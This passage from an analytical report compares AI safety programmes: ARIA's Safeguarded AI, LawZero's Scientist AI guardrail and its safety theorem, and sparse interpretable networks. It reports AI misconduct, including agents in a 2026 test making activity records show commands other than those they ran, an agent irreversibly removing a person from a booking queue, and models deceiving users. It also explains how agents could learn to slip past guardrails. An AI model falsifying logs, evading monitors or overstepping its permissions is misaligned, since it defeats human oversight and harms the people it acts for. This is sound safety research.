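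In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the award. Dalrymple explained the decision in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and METR's measurements showed the same. He now thought that general models would soon have many of the abilities the £18 million was meant to produce. Shortly before applications closed, he told colleagues that he would probably choose none of the teams. The agency's chief technology officer asked why they did not stop at once, and its chief executive agreed that they should.

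ARIA next changed the programme's applications, dropping a planned round of funding for physical systems and turning to cybersecurity. An earlier version of the programme page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, explains that the original plan had allowed for the possibility that companies would not make high-risk AI openly available, but companies had since done so. If anyone can use a dangerous model directly, a gatekeeper protects only the systems whose owners choose to install one. Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, became its director.

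Ammann set out the new plan in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026. It no longer relies on an international agreement to use gatekeepers, which she considers less likely to come in time. The programme now aims to make society more resilient by helping large numbers of AI agents write software and other designs, with proofs that these are correct. One tool is a database that can refuse new entries that lack a valid proof. Others help people review the specifications, where mistakes matter most once a machine checks everything else.

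Ammann chose cybersecurity as the first application because the need is urgent and there is evidence that proofs work there. In an earlier programme run by the American defence research agency DARPA, formally verified software on real systems, including a helicopter, withstood sustained attacks by testers. Such proofs had required steeply more effort as the software grew larger, but Ammann expects AI to change this. Dalrymple's first candidate was a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. Funded teams now work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team attacks what they build.

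The programme is due to end in late 2027. The 2024 plan was for a safer alternative design that would control what a highly capable AI could do. The current plan is to protect the systems such an AI might attack and leave the AI itself unchanged.

### Too slow, or no longer necessary

The best evidence that the original plan was too slow comes from Dalrymple. When he first outlined it in 2022, he expected it to take 5 to 10 years, finishing between 2027 and 2032. Some critics thought 30 to 60 years more likely. In *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he said that preventing the deployment of dangerous superintelligence would have required the design to be ready already. He thinks the research is on schedule, with useful modelling tools due at the end of 2027. But the deadline is now earlier, and the AI Futures Project's latest forecasts put the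 arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in the same year.

The other reading is that frontier models were supplying the plan's parts anyway. This reading is most convincing for writing software and finding proofs. Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics program, work that would take an engineer an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. A specialist team that started in 2026 might have spent its first year building a system that the next general model could outperform. Since Dalrymple had designed the gatekeeper to use frontier models, the programme could benefit from their progress without paying for it.

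However, better models do not provide everything the plan needs. People still have to agree on a description of the power grid and on how much risk to accept. After the cancellation, the programme also had no dedicated team to show that a verified controller could outperform ordinary ones, a demonstration Dalrymple had considered necessary to persuade sceptics. Most importantly, better models do not make rivals willing to agree to restrict their AI. Dalrymple now considers such an agreement unrealistic, partly because of reports in late 2025 that China was trying to end its dependence on the Dutch company ASML for advanced chipmaking machines. Even the possibility that China will succeed gives both sides a reason to keep racing.

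Frontier progress made parts of the design easier to build but left too little time for adoption, so each reading is right about a different stage. ARIA's decision to cancel the £18 million looks sensible on either reading, because a specialist team would have made slow progress on the part that general models were most likely to supply.

The new tools could also affect how much time there is to build safer kinds of AI. Dalrymple hopes that AI companies will train their models on the programme's proof tasks, since a proof checker is much harder to cheat than an ordinary test. This training would make verified software cheaper, but it might also make frontier models more capable.

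### Objections to proofs about the real world

The first difficulty is the size of neural networks. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the maintainer of a widely used software-testing library argues that even a network with a few billion parameters is far too large for existing verification tools. Treating the rounded numbers in a computer as exact would simplify the proof, but the conclusions would no longer apply to the real network. In *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark suggests using an automated tool to extract the method a trained network has learned and rewrite it as an ordinary program, which people can verify. In his example the method was addition, so the approach still needs much more development. Safeguarded AI mostly avoids the problem by leaving the large network unverified and checking only what it produces, such as software or a small network with one job.

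A harder objection is that a proof applies to the model of the world, and the model may be wrong. The same talk argues that the gatekeeper only moves the problem from the AI to the model. In numbers,

P(harm) ≤ proven limit + P(the model is wrong)

If the proven limit is 1 in 10,000 but there is a 1% chance that the model leaves out something important, the overall limit is 1.01%, about a hundred times the proven figure. More proof cannot reduce that 1%, which depends on experiments and human review.

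Andrew Dickson writes in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that engineers verified software for the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars, but had no proof that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and software errors account for roughly 20% of the risk. Removing all such errors would cut a 50% failure rate only to about 40%.

Dalrymple replies that a useful model only has to support claims such as "the chance of three hurricanes at once is below 1%", not predict exactly what will happen. He also argues that the science behind infrastructure is well established and simple enough for experts to check. These arguments answer the claim that such models are impossible. But he imagines thousands or even hundreds of thousands of scientists doing the checking, with help from AI, so the worry that the models will take too long remains.

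Biology is harder to model than a power grid. Dickson notes that a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while the human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. Nobody could use such methods to prove that a new piece of DNA is harmless. A commenter on Dickson's article replied that the actual proposals are narrower, for example a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Dalrymple similarly suggests verifying that an automated factory can make only protective masks. These narrow guarantees are much more realistic, but they protect only against dangers someone has thought to list.

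Dickson also expected AI to help little with such models until it was too late. AI can now prove very difficult theorems, which helps with the search for proofs. But describing the physical world accurately is a different task, and according to Dalrymple, nobody can yet try the programme's tools for it.

The remaining objection is commercial. The talk on overrated verification argues that verified software will not match machine learning at what machine learning does best, and that a tool which only answers questions becomes an agent as soon as someone runs its answers in a loop. Dalrymple accepts a large loss of usefulness and, for the most dangerous systems, would pose only problems with exactly one correct answer. An AI designing a mask, for instance, would have to meet targets for cost, weight and efficiency, then perhaps 50 further criteria to break any ties, and prove that its design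 was the single best one. This would leave it no freedom to hide a message or a flaw in the design.

He estimates that tasks of this kind produce 5% to 12% of GDP. That would satisfy the 5% condition in his game, but a company that used AI only for such tasks would give up most of the market. Tegmark's solution is to ban artificial general intelligence that lacks quantitative safety limits, as governments ban drugs whose makers have not measured the risks.

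### Dalrymple's lower estimate of the danger

According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, in January 2026 Dalrymple cut his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research made no further progress. In the later podcast interview he put the chance of doom below 5%. He now thinks rogue AI will exist, but a larger number of well-behaved systems will be able to contain it. The programme's tools would help those systems cooperate by letting them prove things to one another.

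His earlier pessimism came partly from AlphaGo Zero, which became superhuman at Go by playing against itself, without human examples. He concluded that AI could become highly capable without learning human values. Language models changed his mind because they learn from human writing. *Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?*, by Alfour and davidad, discusses his view that recent models have grasped what goodness is rather than merely copying what people say about it. He points to experiments in which models trained to write insecure code also began to praise Hitler. He argues that if bad behaviour in one area spreads to others, good behaviour should too.

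Outsiders have little evidence for judging this, because Dalrymple relies heavily on his own long conversations with models and admits that he cannot pass on what he learned from them. Gabriel Alfour, who debated him, replied that models regularly lie to him and give contradictory moral answers depending on the prompt. Dalrymple agreed that models often deceive their users. He thinks they understand goodness but do not yet act on it reliably. Such an understanding is a much weaker basis for trust than a proof.

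His reliance on groups of AI systems has a similar weakness. In his example, 20 systems work together, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of turning against its users on any day. A majority will practically never do so on the same day unless the systems share a flaw, which is the problem Dung and Mai identified in stacked safeguards. If the systems always fail together, the chance that all 20 turn against their users is 1 in 1,000 a day, or about 31% over a year. Dalrymple thinks that giving the systems different instructions is probably enough to make their failures independent, and that using models from different companies would help further.

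Dalrymple's new estimate also undermines the 2024 argument for waiting. If competitors put the chance of an accident at 5%, the agreement in his game is stable for less than a year. Dalrymple does not make this calculation, but he similarly says that slowing down is in the players' interest only if everyone knows that the risk is very high, and that the risk now looks lower than it did in 2024.

### Whether current methods are enough

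Some other researchers have become more optimistic too. Transformer reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left a job in AI safety in December 2025 because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work. He expects developers to have many chances to fail and learn from their mistakes, since models improve gradually and no single model is likely to give its owner a decisive advantage. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, also thinks gradual progress lets developers improve their safeguards with each model.

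But Leike does not consider the problem solved. He says researchers are still working "on easy mode" because today's models are not really superhuman. His colleague Evan Hubinger considers supervising systems smarter than people the crucial problem, and nobody has yet tested the methods on such systems. Simple ways of using AI to supervise AI have worked better than Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expected, but he thinks much of this will stop working once models are far superior to people.

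The optimists' estimates, such as a 5% chance of extinction, are also high by the standards of other technologies. The computer scientist Stuart Russell says companies would have to make AI millions of times safer to match what people accept from nuclear reactors, and he doubts they will do so without regulation. Greenblatt estimates that international coordination and heavy investment in safety could reduce the risk from misaligned AI to 7%, which is about the risk Dalrymple expects with no further progress on alignment.

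Much of this disagreement is about evidence that does not exist yet. A group that waited for current methods to fail on superhuman systems before starting on an alternative would have almost no time left. Safeguarded AI will have needed more than three years to produce its first useful modelling tools.

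## Scientist AI, a predictor without goals

Dalrymple's gatekeeper needs people to define harm in a formal language. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award in 2018, considers this essentially impossible wherever people and society are involved. For example, Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe an Australian who asked an AI agent whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system did not check permissions, so it removed the person at the front of the queue and could not undo this. Nobody would have written a mathematical specification for such a case, but most people could explain in ordinary words what was wrong.

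Bengio's non-profit, LawZero, is developing Scientist AI, a system that would judge harm from descriptions in ordinary language. Its core is a predictor, a neural network that takes a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true. Bengio compares it to a climate model, whose results do not depend on what people will do with them. LawZero wants to use the predictor first as a guardrail around existing AI agents and later as the basis of a safer agent.

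### Keeping claims apart from facts

An ordinary language model learns to continue text, so its answer to a question reflects what a person might write next. Scientist AI would learn from the same text after software had rewritten it. In the design that Bengio and colleagues published in mid-2026, the software turns most sentences into "communication acts", records that someone said something, with the source and date. "Our product is safe" becomes "Company X stated on this date that its product is safe". "Hello!", which is neither true nor false, becomes the true statement that a certain person said "Hello!". Only direct measurements, the outputs of programs that someone has run, and proven theorems enter the data as facts.

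Users then ask their questions in the factual form. They ask whether the product is safe, which the predictor has learned to distinguish from whether someone would say it is safe.

However, the data contain few verified facts about psychology, politics or business. The design therefore adds a second trained component, the Explainer, which proposes unobserved statements that could account for an observed one. When a company has called its product safe, one of the proposed statements must be "the product is safe", and the predictor must assign it a probability. Another might be "the company wants to avoid a recall". This trains the predictor on factual statements in fields where nobody has recorded the facts. Bengio told 80,000 Hours in April 2026 that the verified theorems and program outputs are mainly meant to teach the network what the factual form means.

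### Training towards the Bayesian posterior

The training target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that results from starting with a prior belief and updating it on all the data. For a single piece of evidence, the rule is

P( safe | evidence ) = P( evidence | safe ) × P( safe ) / P( evidence )

Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all products are safe, and that companies describe 95% of the safe ones and 80% of the unsafe ones as safe. A company's assurance then raises the probability that its product is safe only from 50% to 54%. Suppose also that an independent test finds a fault in 80% of unsafe products and 10% of safe ones. If the test finds a fault in this company's product, the probability that it is safe drops to 13%. Ten thousand people repeating the company's assurance would hardly change that probability, because the best explanation is that they copied the assurance.

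Scientist AI would apply the rule to an enormous set of statements. Its hypotheses are causal models of the world, and the prior favours those with shorter descriptions. Nobody can calculate such a posterior exactly, so LawZero plans to train a network to approximate it. The training error reaches zero only when every answer matches the posterior. The network can answer immediately, or it can use the Explainer to split the question into simpler statements, estimate each one and average over several explanations. The second method takes longer but leaves a chain of reasoning that people can inspect.

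Bengio and colleagues call the posterior honest because it depends only on the prior and the data. An honest answer can still be wrong if the data are misleading or incomplete.

### No reward for what a prediction causes

Researchers have long discussed "oracle" AI that only answers questions. Bengio argues that an oracle rewarded for accurate predictions over time could gain by lying now if the lie brought it more compute or made the world easier to predict. Some predictions can also come true because people believe them. If voters trust an AI's election forecast enough, whichever candidate it names may win.

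Training must therefore reward the Scientist AI predictor only for how well it explains a fixed set of past data. Developers can train it on questions about the future, including the effects of its own answers, but they must not reward a version of the predictor, or choose it over another, because of those effects. Bengio and colleagues call this property consequence-invariance. If someone later records the effects, the record can go into the data for a future version like any other observation.

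The paper illustrates the argument with a number that moves up or down by one at each step, in a direction influenced by the published forecast. A predictor that steered the number towards +5 would have a mirror image that steered it towards −5. Training must score the two equally, so it does not favour either. The argument fails for a target of 0, which is its own mirror image. In the real world, too, the protection depends on how many equally likely alternatives an outcome has, and the paper does not analyse this.

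### One action on its way through the guardrail

Lu and Bengio give the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. Before the agent starts, people have described the harm to avoid, for instance that an essential service stops working. The program around the predictor, called the scaffold, asks for the probability of this harm if the agent installs the patch and if it does nothing. It converts each probability p into log-odds, ln( p / (1 − p) ), and blocks the action if

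log-odds of harm with the patch − log-odds of harm without it ≥ α

where α is the guardrail's threshold.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the probability of harm is 1% without the patch and 3% with it. The patch then raises the log-odds of harm by 1.12, from −4.60 to −3.48. If the threshold α is 0.69, which corresponds to a doubling of the odds, the guardrail blocks the patch because the increase is above α. The agent then proposes to try the patch on a spare server first. This lowers the estimated probability of harm to 1.2%, which is only 0.18 above the no-patch level in log-odds, so the guardrail allows the installation. Lu and Bengio would also let the surrounding software ask for human approval or further checks. Bengio thinks the threshold is for society to decide, since it may accept more risk of some harms than of others.

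The comparison assumes that doing nothing is the cautious choice. This may not be true for a hospital with a known weakness in its software, and Bengio and colleagues accept that such cases need a separate analysis. Small risks can also accumulate. If α were 0.1 and an agent took 30 actions that each added 0.09 to the log-odds, a 1% risk could grow to 13% without any action being blocked. The paper suggests a risk budget for the whole sequence as one solution but leaves the details to future work.

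The guardrail also needs an accurate description of the action. Lu and Bengio report that when OpenAI tested agents on cybersecurity tasks in 2026, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work independently exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They developed ways to make an activity record show one command when they had run another, and about 7% of the agents examined had tried this on a small scale. A guardrail that relied on such a record would evaluate the wrong action. Lu and Bengio therefore surround the predictor with restricted permissions, independent checks and monitoring that the agent cannot reach.

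### The safety theorem

No trained network will match the posterior perfectly, so Bengio and colleagues ask how likely training is to produce a dangerous predictor. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it, even behind its own guardrail, would raise the log-odds of the chosen harm by more than a set limit. The comparison is with a system that never answers. The theorem is

P( training produces a dangerous predictor ) ≤ C × R

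Untrained, random networks can be grouped by how far their answers are from the posterior. R is the largest share of dangerous networks in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the share in any group. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a billion. If C were instead a trillion, the limit would be 100% and the theorem would be useless.

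The proof is short. At each level of error, the dangerous share starts no higher than R and grows by a factor of at most C, so the average over all levels cannot exceed C × R. This bound is useful only if C and R are small, which the paper argues but does not prove.

The argument about R concerns harms that require many coordinated errors. In one example, the predictor guards a mental-health chatbot, and the harm is that 100 healthy users become severely ill. This might take 100 wrongly approved replies per user, or 10,000 in total. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. C should be small because training contains no signal about which predictors would cause the harm, so it could favour them only by accident.

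The table lists the main assumptions and ways in which each could fail.

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The training data keep claims and facts apart | The rewriting software makes the same mistake consistently |
| Nobody has chosen the data or the prior to steer the result | An attacker plants misleading records on a large scale |
| The harm requires many errors or very large ones | One slightly wrong answer is enough |
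| Dangerous patterns of error are rare among random networks (R is small) | A single misunderstanding produces all the errors together |
| Training does not favour dangerous predictors (C is small) | Something that training rewards happens to go with dangerous errors |
| The exact posterior would be safe behind the guardrail | The data do not reveal the danger, or small risks accumulate |

The theorem does not cover deliberate misuse, mistakes caused by missing data, questions designed to trick the predictor, agents built on the predictor, or groups of predictors that interact. The paper has a simpler result for readers who doubt that C is small. With unlimited compute, the network converges on the posterior and becomes as safe as the posterior would be, but every real training run stops before that point.

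### Doubts about the assumptions

Wiblin reports that critics expect the approach to be less solid in practice than in theory. One reason for doubt is that the chatbot example assumes independent errors. Bengio and colleagues call its figure of 10^−20,000 illustrative, and the theorem does not need that assumption, but the example may make R look much smaller than it is. A neural network uses the same weights for every answer, so if it had learned a wrong idea of how people become dependent on a chatbot, it could misjudge all 10,000 replies. If 1% of predictors had that flaw, the dangerous share would be about 1%.

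The paper replies that a misunderstanding on this scale would conflict with other data, such as paraphrases, contradictions and measurements, so training would penalise it. This is plausible for common topics. It is less convincing for unusual ones, which are likely to include new dangers, because little data would contradict the mistake.

Experiments could refute the claim that R is small but could hardly confirm it. Researchers could refute it by collecting networks with the same level of error and finding many dangerous ones. To be 95% confident that the share of dangerous networks is below one in a billion, they would need a sample of about three billion random networks, none of them dangerous. They also couldn't collect such a sample directly, because random networks almost never have a low error.

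The answers also might not reveal everything the network has learned, a problem AI safety researchers call eliciting latent knowledge. Scientist AI reduces this problem by requiring explanations in ordinary sentences that improve the predictions. Bengio and colleagues accept that information that does not fit into sentences could remain hidden in the weights. They argue that a hidden process could do serious harm only through coordinated errors, which the theorem already covers, but this argument depends on how well they can show that C and R are small.

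Wiblin asked Bengio whether habits learned from mathematics and science would carry over to psychology. Bengio expects that if they did not, the predictor would show low confidence, giving probabilities far from 0 and 1 with wide margins of error, and the guardrail would block the action. This would be safe, but a guardrail that could not assess human affairs would block much of what customers want, and companies might switch it off.

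Bengio's answer also requires the network to recognise when its estimates are unreliable. The paper argues that confident errors become rare as training continues, but only for the kinds of question the predictor usually receives. An agent trying to get past the guardrail might well ask unusual questions.

The method for rewriting the data is also unfinished, since the paper states what the rewriting must achieve but gives no complete algorithm. Wiblin suggested that existing language models could label who said what and compile a set of trusted facts, with some human oversight, so that LawZero could soon train a rough first version. Bengio said this was the plan. It would save time, but models that Bengio does not trust would prepare the data for the model he wants people to trust. He expects a small percentage of errors to make little difference. That is reasonable for random errors, but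 a consistent bias in the labels could teach the predictor to treat some people's claims as facts.

### From guardrail to agent

A scaffold can turn a predictor into an agent. For each possible action, the scaffold would use the predictor to estimate the probability that the action both achieves the user's goal and meets a safety goal. It would then carry out the action with the highest probability.

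A search for the best-looking action also finds the guardrail's mistakes. Suppose the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful action in 1,000, at random. An agent that tries 1,000 harmful actions has a 63% chance of getting at least one approved. Bengio proposes training a single network both to choose actions and to estimate their harm, and keeping it from favouring actions whose harm it cannot estimate reliably. He says the same mathematics then gives the agent a similar guarantee, but the mid-2026 paper leaves the safety of such agents to future work.

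Bengio calls the case of a fully adversarial agent "hopeless", because an imperfect guardrail always has some gap. LawZero's first product would be close to that case, since other companies would train the agents it guards. Those agents would not at first have learned to get past the guardrail, but they could learn to if a company rewarded them for finishing tasks while it was running. The reward would favour actions the guardrail fails to block. A company that installed it would therefore have to keep the guardrail's verdicts out of the agent's training and limit how often the agent could try again.

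It is also unclear how large the guardrail must be. Bengio says it needs less compute than a full agent because it specialises in predicting harm, but in the same interview he warns that an agent could defeat a guardrail less capable than itself. Wiblin estimates that a guardrail as capable as the agent would double the compute required, and Bengio roughly agrees.

### Adapting an existing model or starting from scratch

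LawZero plans two kinds of experiment. In one, researchers train small models (fewer than about 10 billion weights) from scratch, using the new objective and the rewritten data. They compare each model's honesty and capability with those of an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same text. These models would be too weak to compete with commercial ones, but they could come close to meeting the theorem's conditions.

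The other kind starts with a large existing model and continues its training with the new objective and data. This is much cheaper and gives a more capable predictor, but the mathematical guarantee no longer holds, because the argument about R concerns random networks and an existing model has already learned to imitate people and may have picked up their drives. Bengio thinks the result would probably be safe enough anyway. He hopes to show that this training steadily reduces deception without reducing capability.

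So far the support for the design is almost entirely theoretical. In January, Fortune (2026) quoted Bengio as "very confident" that AI without hidden goals is possible, and he later attributed his optimism mostly to mathematical work. The paper reports no experiments. In the April interview he said, without giving figures, that most of the open models LawZero had tried did worse on benchmarks after even a little further training of any kind. He suspects that their developers had fitted them to the benchmarks.

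This makes the planned experiments harder to interpret, because a drop in scores might not be caused by the new objective. LawZero could check by giving a copy of the same model an equal amount of ordinary training. If both copies lost 5 points, the new objective would not be the cause.

### Money and dates

*Most-Cited Computer Expert Wants to Make AI More Trustworthy* (Booth, 2025) reported LawZero's launch on 3 June 2025. According to The Logic, LawZero started with a reported US$30 million from donors and later won a major grant from the Gates Foundation. The Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (February 2026) named LawZero's work as a possible area of cooperation between the two countries.

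The main funding came seven months later. Riehl (2026), in *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, reports that the money will pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and a computing partnership with the Canadian data-centre companies Hypertec and 5C. LawZero (2026) describes the sum as "up to" C$300 million, so the final amount could be smaller.

| Date | Step |
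|---|---|
| June 2025 | Launch, with a reported US$30 million |
| April 2026 | About US$35 million raised from philanthropy, and talks with governments |
| Mid-2026 | Paper with the design and the safety theorem |
| September 2026 | Commitment of up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany |
| Spring 2027 to spring 2028 | End of the "year or two" of engineering that Bengio described in April 2026 |
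| No date | Agent, and training from scratch at frontier scale |

If the engineering goes to plan, LawZero will produce a convincing demonstration two to three years after its launch. Its first working guardrail could then appear in 2027, most likely adapted from an existing model.

Training a frontier-scale model from scratch would cost billions, according to Bengio. Even if the cost were only US$2 billion, the Canadian and German money would cover roughly a tenth of it. LawZero plans to use the demonstration to persuade companies, governments or donors to pay for the rest. The version backed by the theorem therefore depends on a second round of fundraising that cannot properly start until the experiments have succeeded.

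### Whether it would arrive too late

The critics also object that Scientist AI may come too late to matter. Bengio's first answer is that it can reuse most of what companies already have. It keeps the raw text, the network architecture and the basic training algorithm, and changes only the training objective and how the data is presented. Improvements in areas such as memory would carry over too.

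This removes much of the work that a new architecture would require. But the answer is weaker for the newest techniques, because much of the recent progress in frontier models came from reinforcement learning, which the rules for training the predictor forbid. Bengio would instead let the predictor learn from records of what other agents did and what happened next. Nobody yet knows whether this would teach practical skills as well as reinforcement learning does. The Explainer must also propose and test explanations during training. Bengio does not expect the total cost to be significantly different, but LawZero has not shown this at any scale.

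His second answer is that the guardrail comes before the agent. The lognormal model from the start of the report can show how much this helps. Here the median time needed, counted from December 2026, is 1.5 years for a tested and adopted guardrail and 4 years for a frontier-scale agent. Both figures are guesses that allow for some delay after the demonstration. The spreads are unchanged, and the times are assumed to be independent.

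| Median time available | Guardrail in time | Agent in time |
|---|---|---|
| 9 months (AI Futures Project, superhuman AI researcher) | 21% | 3% |
| 2 years (Patel, AI that matches the best AI researchers) | 63% | 21% |
| 13 years (Erdil, full automation) | 99% | 91% |

The milestones differ, and the figures assume that both designs eventually work. If each had only a 50% chance of working, every percentage would halve. The table still shows that the critics' objection is much stronger against the agent than against the guardrail. On the shortest forecast, the agent has almost no chance without a slowdown.

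The guardrail saves this time by giving up much of what makes the design distinctive. An early version would probably be an adapted language model, not covered by the theorem, guarding an agent that someone else had trained. It would be useful mainly as a second opinion. Wiblin notes that Anthropic uses its Mythos model to monitor Mythos, and argues that even a less capable judge would help if it were built very differently. An adapted model would differ less from ordinary models than one trained from scratch, because it may keep flaws from their shared pretraining. Before selling anything, LawZero could measure how much its guardrail adds by counting how often it catches harmful actions that existing monitors miss.

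Bengio says the programme should offer something useful however much time it has. A rough guardrail could reduce the risk a little, which would allow more time to develop the agent. The guardrail would be most useful if it were ready before companies let AI design its successors, the step Bengio most wants them to avoid.

His third answer is that even an uncertain route deserves funding, because he considers a 1% chance of human extinction unacceptable. That reason alone would justify almost any project with some chance of success. Wiblin puts the case for simple fixes instead. If the present risk of disaster were 50% and they could cut it to 10%, they would be worth four times as much as eliminating the rest.

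Bengio replies that both kinds of work can be done at once, and that his would cost a fraction of what companies spend. Suppose the guardrail has a 21% chance of being ready in time and a 50% chance of working, and that if it did both, it would cut the risk of disaster from 10% to 8%. The expected reduction in risk is about 0.2 percentage points. That is a large benefit for C$300 million if the disaster is human extinction. Deciding where researchers should work is harder, because those who join LawZero cannot also improve the safeguards that companies already use. On these numbers, they should join only if their work on existing safeguards would reduce the risk by less than 0.2 points.

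## Sparse neural networks that people can read

Bengio and colleagues accept that some of what Scientist AI learns could stay hidden in its weights. If people could read the network, they could look for that knowledge. They would see more than in *AI 2027*, where people can read a model's written reasoning but not the calculation that produced it.

### Why ordinary networks are hard to read

In an ordinary, "dense" network, each neuron connects to thousands of others, and most neurons seem to do several unrelated jobs. One proposed cause is superposition, in which the network handles many more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons that other concepts also use.

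Knowing the concepts would not be enough to make a dense network readable. The Transformer Circuits Thread, a research series from Anthropic, describes "interference weights", connections that are useless or even harmful to the network's behaviour. They exist because so many concepts share limited space. Two concepts that never occur together can be strongly connected, and a reader would mistake that connection for part of a mechanism.

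Researchers usually try to untangle a network after training, using a second network to translate its activity into separate concepts. They can't be sure that the first network uses those concepts.

### Setting most weights to zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small transformers to predict Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. The networks started dense and usually became sparser over the first half of training, until only about 1 weight in 1,000 was left in the sparsest models. A neuron with so few connections can't easily spread a concept over many others. To give the network room for separate concepts, the team made it wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same.

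Most of these models had eight layers and could take in only 256 tokens at a time. The team struggled to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

### How one circuit closes a quotation

A circuit is the part of a network that carries out a particular task. In Python, a piece of text that opens with a single quotation mark must close with a single one, and the same goes for double marks. One sparse model does this in three steps:

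1. In the first layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. A second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. At the end of the text, an attention mechanism uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark, ignoring the tokens in between.
3. It copies the second neuron's signal to the end, where a positive value makes the model predict a double mark and a negative value a single one.

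The circuit has 12 nodes (individual neurons and channels) and 9 connections. Its main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, few enough for a person to examine every one.

Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It measures how deeply the lists are nested by averaging a bracket signal over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues realised that a long list should dilute this average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The full model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. Reading the circuit therefore let the researchers predict a failure before anyone had seen it, which ordinary testing can't do.

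### Testing the explanations

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, an automatic procedure removed as many nodes as it could while the model still performed well, fixing each removed node at its average value. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller in a sparse model than in a dense model that predicted code equally well. When the researchers removed only the circuit, the model did much worse at the task. They then interpreted three circuits by hand, with about a day of work on each.

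A small circuit can still give a false explanation. Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the work on English sentences and also found that sparse models usually had smaller circuits. But the procedure also found a circuit for a nonsense task, in which "is" had to follow male names and "when" had to follow female ones. That circuit had about 30 nodes and over 95% accuracy. The circuit for a sensible task, choosing "he" or "she", had about 10 nodes.

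In another task, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to refer to the first of two people. Drori's training examples always paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second person. The procedure often found only this shortcut, which fails when both people have the same gender. The full model got 81% of those cases right, so it must have been using a different method.

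Drori mostly set removed nodes to zero instead of their average, which gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. Drori blames the procedure for finding circuits and draws no conclusion about sparse training itself. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) separately supports the training method. It finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in dense models.

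Drori's result also affects how much AI could speed up this research. Circuit size is easy to measure automatically, so AI agents could probably make circuits much smaller. But unless researchers first find a better measure, the agents might produce explanations that are short but wrong.

### The extra compute

Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as a dense model of comparable ability, both to train and to run. Developing a leading system already costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so even a 100-fold increase would bring the cost to tens of billions.

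Much of the inefficiency of sparse networks comes from computer chips. The fastest circuits on an AI chip multiply solid blocks of numbers, but a sparse network's nonzero weights are scattered. On Nvidia's H100, these circuits perform about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for the chip's more flexible circuits. It is therefore usually faster to treat a sparse network as dense and multiply all the zeros too. Gao and colleagues see room for improvement, but argue that even a chip designed for sparse networks could not match one designed for dense networks, because the wiring to route each weight separately takes up space.

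### Converting compute into delay

Better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed for a given capability every year. If they divide it by g each year, a design that costs F times as much becomes affordable on the original budget after t years, when gᵗ = F. Hence

delay = ln F / ln g

The best-known recent estimate of g comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who used the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assumed that

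capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where b reflects the quality of the algorithms and data. Within a family of models trained in the same way, only compute varies, so they could estimate k from three families of Meta's Llama models. The average was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

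With a sixfold yearly gain, an illustrative 100-fold compute requirement means a delay of 2.6 years, and a 1,000-fold requirement means a delay of 3.9 years. But the gains for the three Llama families varied widely, at about 4, 5 and 20, and the full range of uncertainty is from 1 (no gain) to 50. The table shows the delay in years.

| Cost factor | Fourfold yearly gain | Sixfold yearly gain | Twentyfold yearly gain |
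|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 3.3 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 5.0 | 3.9 | 2.3 |

All these figures are based on the assumption that sparse networks benefit from the gains as much as dense ones do. Better training data would probably help both, but a faster way to multiply dense blocks of numbers would not help a method that tries to skip the zeros. Ho and colleagues also warn that the yearly gain may depend on the scale of training, and sparse models have so far been tiny.

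The formula also assumes a fixed budget. If the developers of the sparse design could triple their compute spending every year (an invented figure), compute and algorithms together would improve 18-fold a year, and the delays would be 1.6 and 2.4 years.

### A lag that does not close by itself

A sparse design that always needs 100 times as much compute as an equally capable standard model would match today's frontier models in mid-2029. The frontier would have advanced by 2.6 years by then, so the design would still be 2.6 years behind.

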